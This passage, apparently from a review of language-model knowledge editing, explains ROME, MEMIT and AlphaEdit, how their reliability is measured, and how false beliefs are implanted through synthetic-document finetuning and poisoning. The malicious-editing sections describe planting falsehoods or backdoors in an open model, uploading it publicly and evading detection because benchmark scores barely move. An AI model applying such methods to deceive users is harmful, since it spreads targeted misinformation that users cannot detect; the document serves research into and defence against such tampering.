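W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

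Here k* is the key for the subject, such as France, and v* is an output that would make the model give the new answer, such as Lyon. The difference v* − Wk* is the change needed in the layer's output. The matrix C records which directions keys usually take, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. The denominator scales the change so that W′k* equals v* exactly. Of all the matrices that satisfy this condition, W′ changes the outputs for existing keys least, measured by squared error.

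The researchers find k* by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at its last token. They find v* by searching numerically for a vector that makes the new answer probable. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country.

### A worked edit

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

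W′k − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The number s is the share of the intended change that reaches k. Suppose C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and k* = (1, 0). Then s is the first number in k. A reworded question about the capital of France, with key (0.8, 0.6), receives 80% of the change, and an unrelated fact with key (0.3, 0.95) receives 30%.

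These shares measure how much of the change reaches each question, not the probability that its answer flips. If "Lyon" overtakes "Paris" only once 90% of the change arrives, the reworded question still gets the answer "Paris". The unrelated fact may also keep its answer, but 30% of the change could flip it if that answer was only slightly ahead of a rival. An edit can therefore fail to change the answer to a reworded question while changing the answer to an unrelated one. A broader edit would reach more rewordings but also affect unrelated facts more.

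The model computes the key at the subject's last token, so words that come after the subject cannot affect it. A question about France's currency can therefore have the same key as one about its capital, and an edit to the capital then applies in full to both. Only the choice of v* keeps the edit from changing other facts about France.

### How single edits scored

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one. They also tested whether the edit left the true answer in place for similar subjects. The table gives the percentage of cases with the desired result.

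| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

By this measure, a single ROME edit worked for nearly all rewordings and had little effect on other facts. But the test compares only two answers, so a model can pass without stating the new fact.

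When GPT-2 XL generated free text after an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, it described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though neither detail was in the edit. The edits also worked in only one direction, like facts learned in training. Changing what the model says about both the Space Needle and Seattle's landmark therefore takes two edits.

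### Where a fact is stored doesn't show where to edit it

ROME's success does not confirm, as it first seemed to, that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but editing still worked on them. ROME's average score for raising the new answer's probability was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

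At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed more strongly to that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running vector. An edit can add enough evidence for "Lyon" to outweigh "Paris" without changing the weights that supply "Paris". The second recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found would make this easier. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and it doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

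Longer answers suggest that the old fact often survives the edit. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues (*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, 2026), an edited model would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then correct itself and say Paris. With five editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, models took back the new answer in 4–29% of responses to direct questions. The rate was higher when the question mentioned both the old and the new answer. Across both kinds of question, it reached nearly 30% for AlphaEdit, a more recent method.

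Li and colleagues also put the false answer at the start of an unedited model's reply, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, contradicted it 95.6% of the time. A model that knows the truth should correct a false statement, so this result is weak support for their conclusion that replacing isolated facts is flawed in principle. The edited models contradicted the false answer much less often, so the edits changed more than the first few words. Adding a made-up explanation of how the tower moved to Rome cut the unedited model's rate to 6.6%, which suggests that a false fact is more stable when the model also has a story that accounts for it.

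### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, from several of the same researchers, inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, give its formula for one layer as

W′ = W + (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of V are the outputs they should produce. The term KKᵀ represents the new keys and C represents the existing ones, so the formula balances inserting the new facts against preserving old outputs. Unlike ROME, it doesn't require the new keys to produce exactly the outputs in V. For example, with a single new key (1, 0) and C the identity, one layer would make only half of the intended change.

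*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect old facts. The method collects the keys of the facts to preserve in a matrix K₀, computes a projection P for which PK₀ = 0, and multiplies every change to the weights by P (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). The projected change has no effect on the preserved keys, so the outputs for those facts should stay the same, however large the edit is. Another term in the calculation limits interference with earlier edits.

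In the worked example, suppose AlphaEdit preserves the unrelated fact with key (0.3, 0.95). If we ignore the method's other terms, that fact receives none of the change instead of 30%. But the edit has to point in a different direction, so the reworded question with key (0.8, 0.6) receives 61% instead of 80%. A real layer has thousands of directions rather than two, so protecting one fact usually weakens the edit's effect on reworded questions much less. But the number of directions is still limited, and AlphaEdit can edit only in those that the preserved facts don't use.

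The guarantee also covers only the sample of facts in K₀. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original test by making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The new answer was more probable than the old one on 99% of edited prompts and 93% of rewordings, close to the published results. But the score for similar subjects whose answers should not have changed fell from 89% to 69%.

### Realistic tests of edited models

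These scores depend heavily on how researchers test the edited model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions that they compiled from three existing question-answering datasets. Under realistic conditions, the edited Llama 2 7B answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, while earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%.

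Much of the gap comes from *teacher forcing*. One QAEdit question asks whom Grete Stern married. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" before checking whether the model predicts "Coppola", so a model that would have started with another name can still get the surname right. Earlier testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they missed any false statement or retraction that followed. They often used the same prompt for editing and testing, and gave credit for partly correct answers.

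Yang and colleagues instead let the model write freely, added ordinary instructions to the prompt and had another language model mark the reply. These are their results for QAEdit with Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Method | Earlier test | Realistic test | Realistic test, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
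| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

GRACE and WISE store new facts in components added to the model rather than in its original weights. They scored so low mainly because the models gave the correct answer and then continued with errors. Without these two methods, the average for Llama 2 would be 52% rather than 38.5%. Methods that edit the original weights therefore do better than the overall average, but they still fail on a large share of questions, even with one edit at a time. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across methods fell to about 10%.

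### Dependence on the preceding text

An edit can also fail because a question lacks the text that came before the fact during editing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contained several new facts, using fine-tuning methods rather than rank-one edits.

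The models recalled facts from late in a passage much less well than facts from the beginning. On two measures of similarity to the right answer, scores fell by up to 38% and 56%. For example, if a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may learn to predict the World Cup only after the sentence about his birth. When Zhou and colleagues put the earlier text back in front of the question, without revealing the answer, the probability of the right answer recovered almost completely. The weights therefore contained the fact, but the question alone was not enough to retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had a similar problem when it had seen only one biography of each person.

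The obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Splitting passages into sentences helped slightly with later facts but made the early ones worse, perhaps because the separated sentences no longer showed whom "he" referred to. Training on paraphrases reduced recall at every position. Varied wording helped a lot in the biography experiments, but those paraphrases also changed the order of the facts, which would break the link between a fact and the sentence before it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their own paraphrases may have added noise or strengthened the dependence on context.

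Their method, COIN, penalises the model when its prediction from the whole preceding passage differs from its prediction from only the last few tokens. By their measure, COIN reduced the dependence on context by 45.2%.

### Several edits to one subject

Real updates often change several facts about the same subject, as when a company replaces its chief executive and moves its headquarters. Such edits conflict in methods like ROME and MEMIT because the facts have the same key but need different outputs. A variant called MEMIT-Merge searches for a single output that supports both facts. Liu and colleagues found that models edited this way could complete the original sentences but often failed when a user asked a question or gave an instruction.

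They compared two quantities on 200 examples in Qwen2.5-7B. The *tolerance* is how much random noise they could add to the edited output before the model stopped reliably giving the right answer. It was about 93 for a single fact, but about 23 when one output was used for several facts. The *deviation* is how far the output moved when the form of the question changed. It averaged about 26, slightly more than the tolerance for several facts.

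Liu and colleagues attribute part of this deviation to the matrix C. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so keys vary more in the first direction than in the second. If the edited key is (0.8, 0.6), ROME's formula changes the output for a reworded question with key (0.6, 0.8) by 115% of the change for the edited key. With the identity matrix as C, the figure would be 96%, so C makes the output more sensitive to wording. C also reduces the edit's effect on facts whose keys lie in the first direction. The output for an unrelated key of (1, 0) changes by 38% instead of 80%.

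They argue that models rarely need this protection. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys for different wordings of a fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.88–0.92, while the keys for different subjects averaged only 0.04. The worked edit used 0.8 and 0.3, so it exaggerates both problems for a typical pair of keys. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the deviation to about 17, below the tolerance.

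The comparison is only suggestive, because random noise and a change of wording may move the output in different directions. An average deviation also doesn't show which individual questions fail. Still, the comparison could explain why edits that work for one fact about a subject become unreliable when there are several.

### Long sequences of edits

A small overlap between subjects also matters more as edits accumulate. If an unrelated fact receives 4% of each change, one edit will barely affect it. But 1,000 changes of similar size in unrelated directions would add up to roughly √1000 × 4%, or 126% of a single change, which could disturb the fact as much as editing it directly.

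AlphaEdit aims to prevent this. Suresh and Hariharan found that its performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, found that damage appeared earlier. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits and checked whether models gave the new answer, whether they still gave it when the question was reworded, and whether their answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. General ability is an average over five other tests, and all figures are percentages.

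| Model | Method | New answer | Reworded | Unrelated answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No edit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 54.8 |
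| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LocFT-BF | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KLOD | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 50.5 |

LocFT-BF and KLOD fine-tune a single weight matrix. KLOD, the researchers' own method, stops raising the probability of a new answer once it reaches 85%, and penalises other changes in the model's predictions. Both methods train on all 3,000 facts together in several passes, so their results are weak evidence about edits made one after another. Even with KLOD, more than half of the unrelated answers changed.

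AlphaEdit scored 80% on Llama 3 in Jeong and colleagues' test, whereas Suresh and Hariharan reported near-perfect scores for a similar number of edits. The gap is probably mainly because Jeong and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top prediction, while Suresh and Hariharan required it only to rank above the old one. Jeong and colleagues also used the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their main test still relies on teacher forcing, so scores could be lower in ordinary use.

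### Damage to how a model weighs evidence

Editing can damage more than a model's accuracy on unedited facts. When a system adds search results to the prompt, the model can answer from its memory or from those results. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B affected which source the model used for unedited facts.

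The main test used 174 facts that the model originally knew well. Each came with passages that agreed with the model, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made the same claim with unsupported authority. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer:

margin = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A large positive or negative margin means the model is confident in its choice. If confidence predicts accuracy, a system can accept the confident choices and send the others to a person. Anand measured how well it does by ranking choices by confidence, calculating the error rate among the most confident ones at every cut-off, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

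For example, suppose a model makes four choices and one is wrong. If it is least confident about the wrong one, the error rates for its one, two, three and four most confident choices are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If it is most confident about the wrong one, the error rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. The model is 75% accurate in both cases, but in the second its confidence is misleading.

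The table shows the increase in this error score and the accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Increase in error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise the size of the LoRA edits | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits, cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
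| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.164 |

Cautious LoRA editing left the MMLU score unchanged, but it raised the error score about 20 times as much as random noise did. General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this, because noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% raised the error score by only 0.088. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its own answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to follow the passage. In both cases, the model became worse at choosing correctly between the two.

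The unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that the LoRA edits left the model's other abilities intact. Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, and a sample that small could easily miss a drop of a few points. Perplexity also tripled, so the edits affected the model's general predictions.

After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B scored no better than chance on MMLU. MEMIT did the same to Mistral 7B but did little harm to Qwen's score. Anand used the published settings but estimated the typical keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which could have contributed to the collapse. The smaller sample is unlikely to be the only cause of AlphaEdit's failure on Qwen2.5-7B, since Jeong and colleagues saw it too.

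In all these runs, 100% of the edits still passed the standard test. A badly damaged model can pass because it only has to rank the new answer above the old one. In a final test, Anand gave models a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 45% with MEMIT and 47% with cautious LoRA. Real searches would rarely return such a difficult set every time, so these figures measure the effect of editing under unusually hard conditions.

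### Malicious editing

Planting a falsehood takes only a few edits, so an attacker can avoid the failures that appear after thousands. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that this makes editing attractive to attackers. Free software makes editing easy, and MEMIT can insert ten facts into a 7-billion-weight model in less than three minutes. Other researchers have already used editing to add backdoors, bias and medical falsehoods such as "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", and to weaken safety training.

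The position paper also describes how an edited model could reach users. An attacker downloads an open model, improves it at summarising news, adds a few false facts and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face. At the time of the paper, such sites did not check whether the training an uploader described accounted for every change to the model. Users who noticed a false answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

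In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues reply to three objections. Some researchers say that editing ruins models, but they point out that later versions of ROME avoid the collapse that some single edits caused. The tests with thousands of edits show that this is still a problem for large updates, though not for an attacker who wants to plant one claim. The second objection is that most people use commercial chatbots, whose weights outsiders can't change. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with private data often run open models, and that an employee could tamper with a commercial one. The third is that unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. They answer that edits can be more targeted and so may escape checks for broad patterns.

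The paper shows that such an attack is feasible but doesn't document one against real users. Its claim that edits are precise and reliable is based partly on the older tests that Yang and colleagues criticise.

### What malicious edits do to reasoning

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of malicious edits more directly. Editing Llama 3 8B with ROME raised how often the model gave the planted answer to single-step questions from 22% to 99%. On related questions, such as those using another name for the subject, the rate rose only to 58%.

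Planted facts had much less effect on longer chains of reasoning. If an edit changes a country's head of state, a question about the head of state of the country where someone was born should get a new answer. ROME made the model give every planted fact when asked directly, but it raised how often the model gave the expected new answer to such multi-step questions only from 16% to 21%. MEMIT raised it from 15% to 16%. This measure doesn't show whether the remaining answers were true or new errors.

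Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits reliably corrupt reasoning, but their evidence for weight edits is convincing mainly on single-step questions. Their high success rates for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 come from putting false statements in the prompt, which does not change the weights.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B's general ability after using ROME to insert misinformation. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes/no questions, from 33.0% to 31.9% on general knowledge and from 85.2% to 83.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stayed at 99.6%, which is implausibly high for this model, so that result may not be reliable. The researchers averaged over only five edits per dataset, which is realistic for a targeted attack but doesn't show the effect of large updates.

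### Why a tampered model can look normal

A few edits barely change a model's score on a standard test, just as poisoning barely changed the medical models' scores. If one question in a test of 1,000 depends on the edited fact, the score changes by 0.1 percentage points. For a model that scores 60%, the uncertainty from the choice of questions alone is about 1.5 points.

An edit's effects on other facts are also hard to detect with general tests. In the same benchmark, only 42% of Llama 3 8B's answers to questions outside the scope of an edit stayed the same after editing with ROME. Scores on the general tests barely changed, perhaps because few of their questions were close to the edited facts, or because some of the changed answers had been wrong to begin with.

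Tests designed for editing are more sensitive, but the tester has to know which fact to ask about. An attacker who plants a claim about one drug or one politician can leave everything else almost unchanged. To detect the change, a user would have to ask about that claim in a wording that the edit affects, and already know the right answer.

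## How far an implanted falsehood spreads

A model that gives a planted answer when asked directly may or may not use that answer elsewhere. Suppose training has taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It might give the wrong temperature in a quiz but still write a recipe with the right one, or it might put the wrong temperature into an oven's software. The software error would do more harm, and we could not predict it from the quiz answer.

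### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use *belief depth* to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact from pretraining. They test whether a model applies the claim in related contexts, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. "Belief" here refers to these measurable properties.

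They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims fall into four classes:

| Class | Example | What contradicts it in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Before the training cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
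| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then tried to implant it in three ways. For prompting, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. For editing, they split the description into single statements and inserted these with AlphaEdit. For *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted, and trained the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

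Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth better. It skipped ambiguous responses, so the scores cover only the clear ones.

### Use, challenge and internal resemblance

To test whether models used the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models usually responded in line with the implanted claims after prompting or SDF, except for the egregious ones, but mostly did not after editing.

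Only SDF models kept the implanted claims when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed. SDF models also tended to maintain the implanted claims through four rounds of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions.

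The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods they used to lengthen its reasoning consistently reduced its use of the false claims. The model switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. Reasoning helps models recall facts they already store, but here the model usually continued from whichever version came up first.

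Contrary evidence in the prompt was more effective. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models stopped giving many of their false answers. However, a false search result changed the unmodified model's answers about as much, so the effect probably comes from how strongly models follow documents in the prompt rather than from a weakness of the implanted claims.

For the internal test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. After prompting or SDF, the probes mostly classified the false claims as true and the real facts as false. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false across 59 topics, then tested them on the sixtieth. They identified most of the false claims but missed every SDF claim about events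 after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A probe can separate claims for reasons other than truth. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and one of these probes relied partly on features related to what is normal or expected. True implanted facts were included to control for such differences, but they may not have controlled for all of them.

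Claims given in a prompt passed the ordinary probes and influenced related tasks, but the models often dropped the claims under pressure. The probes may therefore measure what a model treats as true in the current conversation rather than what its weights contain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing. AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, whereas these claims were stories that the researchers had to break into pieces. The model could not connect the pieces when they had too little context, and the edit attached to the wrong words when they had too much. Adding more rewordings of each statement didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting a story, which is harder than changing the city a model gives as a country's capital.

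### Which claims were hard to implant

SDF was least reliable for egregious claims. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and even to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. But it could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text.

The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well SDF would work, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

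False answers usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1–5 million tokens. More documents, and more varied ones, helped implant egregious claims. For one such claim, belief on open-ended questions was 80% when the model trained once on 40,000 documents, but 50% when it trained repeatedly on 2,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, far fewer documents, 250, were enough to install a trigger. This difference would make sense if facts the model already holds make a false claim harder to implant, but the training methods also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

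Warnings inside the documents gave little protection. Slocum and colleagues added a notice that each document was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief only in the egregious claims, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. Removing all signs of a credible source also made almost no difference. Implanting failed when the model was trained on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. It learned to pretend under that instruction and answered normally without it.

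If the same holds for pretraining, a web page that repeats a rumour under a "false" label could still teach a model the rumour.

### The capital-guessing game

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured something narrower than belief depth, with stricter controls. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used the models' answers to play a game called Guess the Capital.

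Each round has a board of eight cities: the true capital, the false one from training and six others. A computer program names four of the cities and asks the model whether the capital is among them, yes or no. After seven such questions, the program picks a city by a fixed rule, so its choices can change only if the model's answers change. The model never sees the whole board, and its training includes no examples of the game.

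Some models tend to answer "true" to everything. To cancel this, the researchers score each group of four cities, S, against the other four, Sᶜ:

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(Sᶜ)])

Here ℓ is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false", and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A value of at least 0.5 counts as a yes. Suppose a model's bias towards "true" adds 1 to ℓ on every question, and its knowledge adds 2 when the capital is in the group and subtracts 2 when it isn't. If the capital is in S, then ℓ(S) is 3 and ℓ(Sᶜ) is −1. Half the difference is 2, the same as it would be without the bias.

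Every city has its own pattern of correct answers to the seven questions, and any two patterns differ on four questions. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. Suppose the model correctly answers the three questions that have the same answer for Paris and Berlin. The program then picks Berlin if at least three of the other four answers fit Berlin. If only two do, Paris, Berlin and one other city tie, and the program uses the model's confidence to choose among them.

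Each poisoned model has a *matched truthful control*, a model trained on the same number of statements in the same order, but with the true capital in each. The control is necessary because models make mistakes in the game even without poisoning, and because further training can damage a model whether or not the text is true.

In the runs with the two smallest models, the training data already contained 465 statements of the true capital for each of 11 target countries. The researchers added 1,000 more statements per country, false for the poisoned model and true for its control. False text made up about 35% of the poisoned model's training tokens, a much larger share than a realistic attack on pretraining would achieve.

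The table shows the results, in percent, for all eight models at 1,000 statements per country. The direct test compares the probabilities of the two capitals as completions of a sentence.

| Model | Direct test favours false capital, poisoned | False capital chosen in game, control | False capital chosen in game, poisoned | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
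| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

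The poisoned models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests, but they chose it in the game only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than their controls did. In the six models given four times the dose, this increase reached at most 17.2 points.

The program's error correction explains only part of the gap, because most of the effect had disappeared before the program combined any answers. The smallest model favoured the false capital in 100% of direct tests and in 94.5% of choices among all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the two capitals, it favoured the false side on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthful models.

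A likely reason is that the model learned the false capital from short sentences built on five templates that all named the country before the city. It had learned the true capital in pretraining, probably from many kinds of text. As in the biography experiments, a fact learned from more varied wording would be easier to recall when answering a new kind of question.

### Why a correct answer can hide a distorted decision

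The direct test can also miss damage. When the training data contained 500 false statements per country and 465 true ones, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These facts would have passed a check of the models' answers. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model chose the false capital and its control chose the true one, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-weight model. Two truthful models differed in this way on only 3 and 1.5 such boards on average.

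A direct test with two options records only which one is ahead. For the facts that passed this test in the smallest model, the true capital was still ahead, but its lead in log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. It went from being about 100 million times as probable per token as the false capital to only 1.16 times as probable. A different question can easily reverse such a small lead. Where the false capital won the direct test, its average lead was only 0.30, so the facts that failed had changed by similar amounts to those that passed.

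Counting only choices of the false capital would miss many of the errors that training on false statements caused. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they can point to a third city. Consistent with this, the smallest model got worse only at questions that separated the true and false capitals, where accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7%. On questions that put both capitals in the same group, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 76.2%.

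Writing out intermediate steps can spread the falsehood further. Tian and Rizoiu asked models which currency is used in a country's capital, or which continent the capital is on. When a poisoned 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model gave only the answer, it correctly named the euro for France. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote the false capital, London, and then pound sterling. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models of this size, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer.

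This result is exploratory, and only four prompts met the researchers' strict conditions, which included checking that the model could name the false city's currency. A model can also recall France's currency without first recalling its capital, so a correct short answer doesn't rule out the false claim affecting its other reasoning.

### The bushfire posts

Real misinformation usually comes with a story, so Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police update of 6 January 2020, officers had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

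The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, a much smaller share than in the capital experiments. The models then answered 12 prompts that did not contain the claim, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing.

Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 included a claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The count varied considerably across the three runs on false posts (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but no control run had more than one.

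Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of people arrested for arson as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for the original number would therefore miss more than half of the false accounts.

To find out what carried the claim, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row covers 12 answers from three runs:

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
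|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 | 5 |

Models learned the arrest claim from the wording even when the number beside it was correct, and never from the number alone. A model could therefore pass a check on the figure of 24 and still say that 24 people were "arrested for arson". The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 12 answers per row and one family of claims, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in every run.

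The figures also affected a simple decision. The researchers asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The correct answer exceeds neither. Between an early point in training and the end, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. By the end, 15 of the 22 early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

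Much of this error would have occurred anyway, since models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions and those trained on corrected posts made 48. No model gave the correct number at the end, so a model this small may be unable to learn it reliably from 100 passages. The arrest claim is better evidence of what the models learned from the posts, because the control models almost never produced it.

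### Neighbouring claims and general ability

A planted claim could also change a model's answers to statements that would probably be true if the claim were. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools might have updated their science lessons in 2025. In a small informal experiment with SDF and probes, a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model rated such consequences as more probable after training on each of three false claims. An 8-billion-weight model clearly did so for only one of the three, although its rating of the planted claim rose each time. The experiment used only 20 related statements per claim, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

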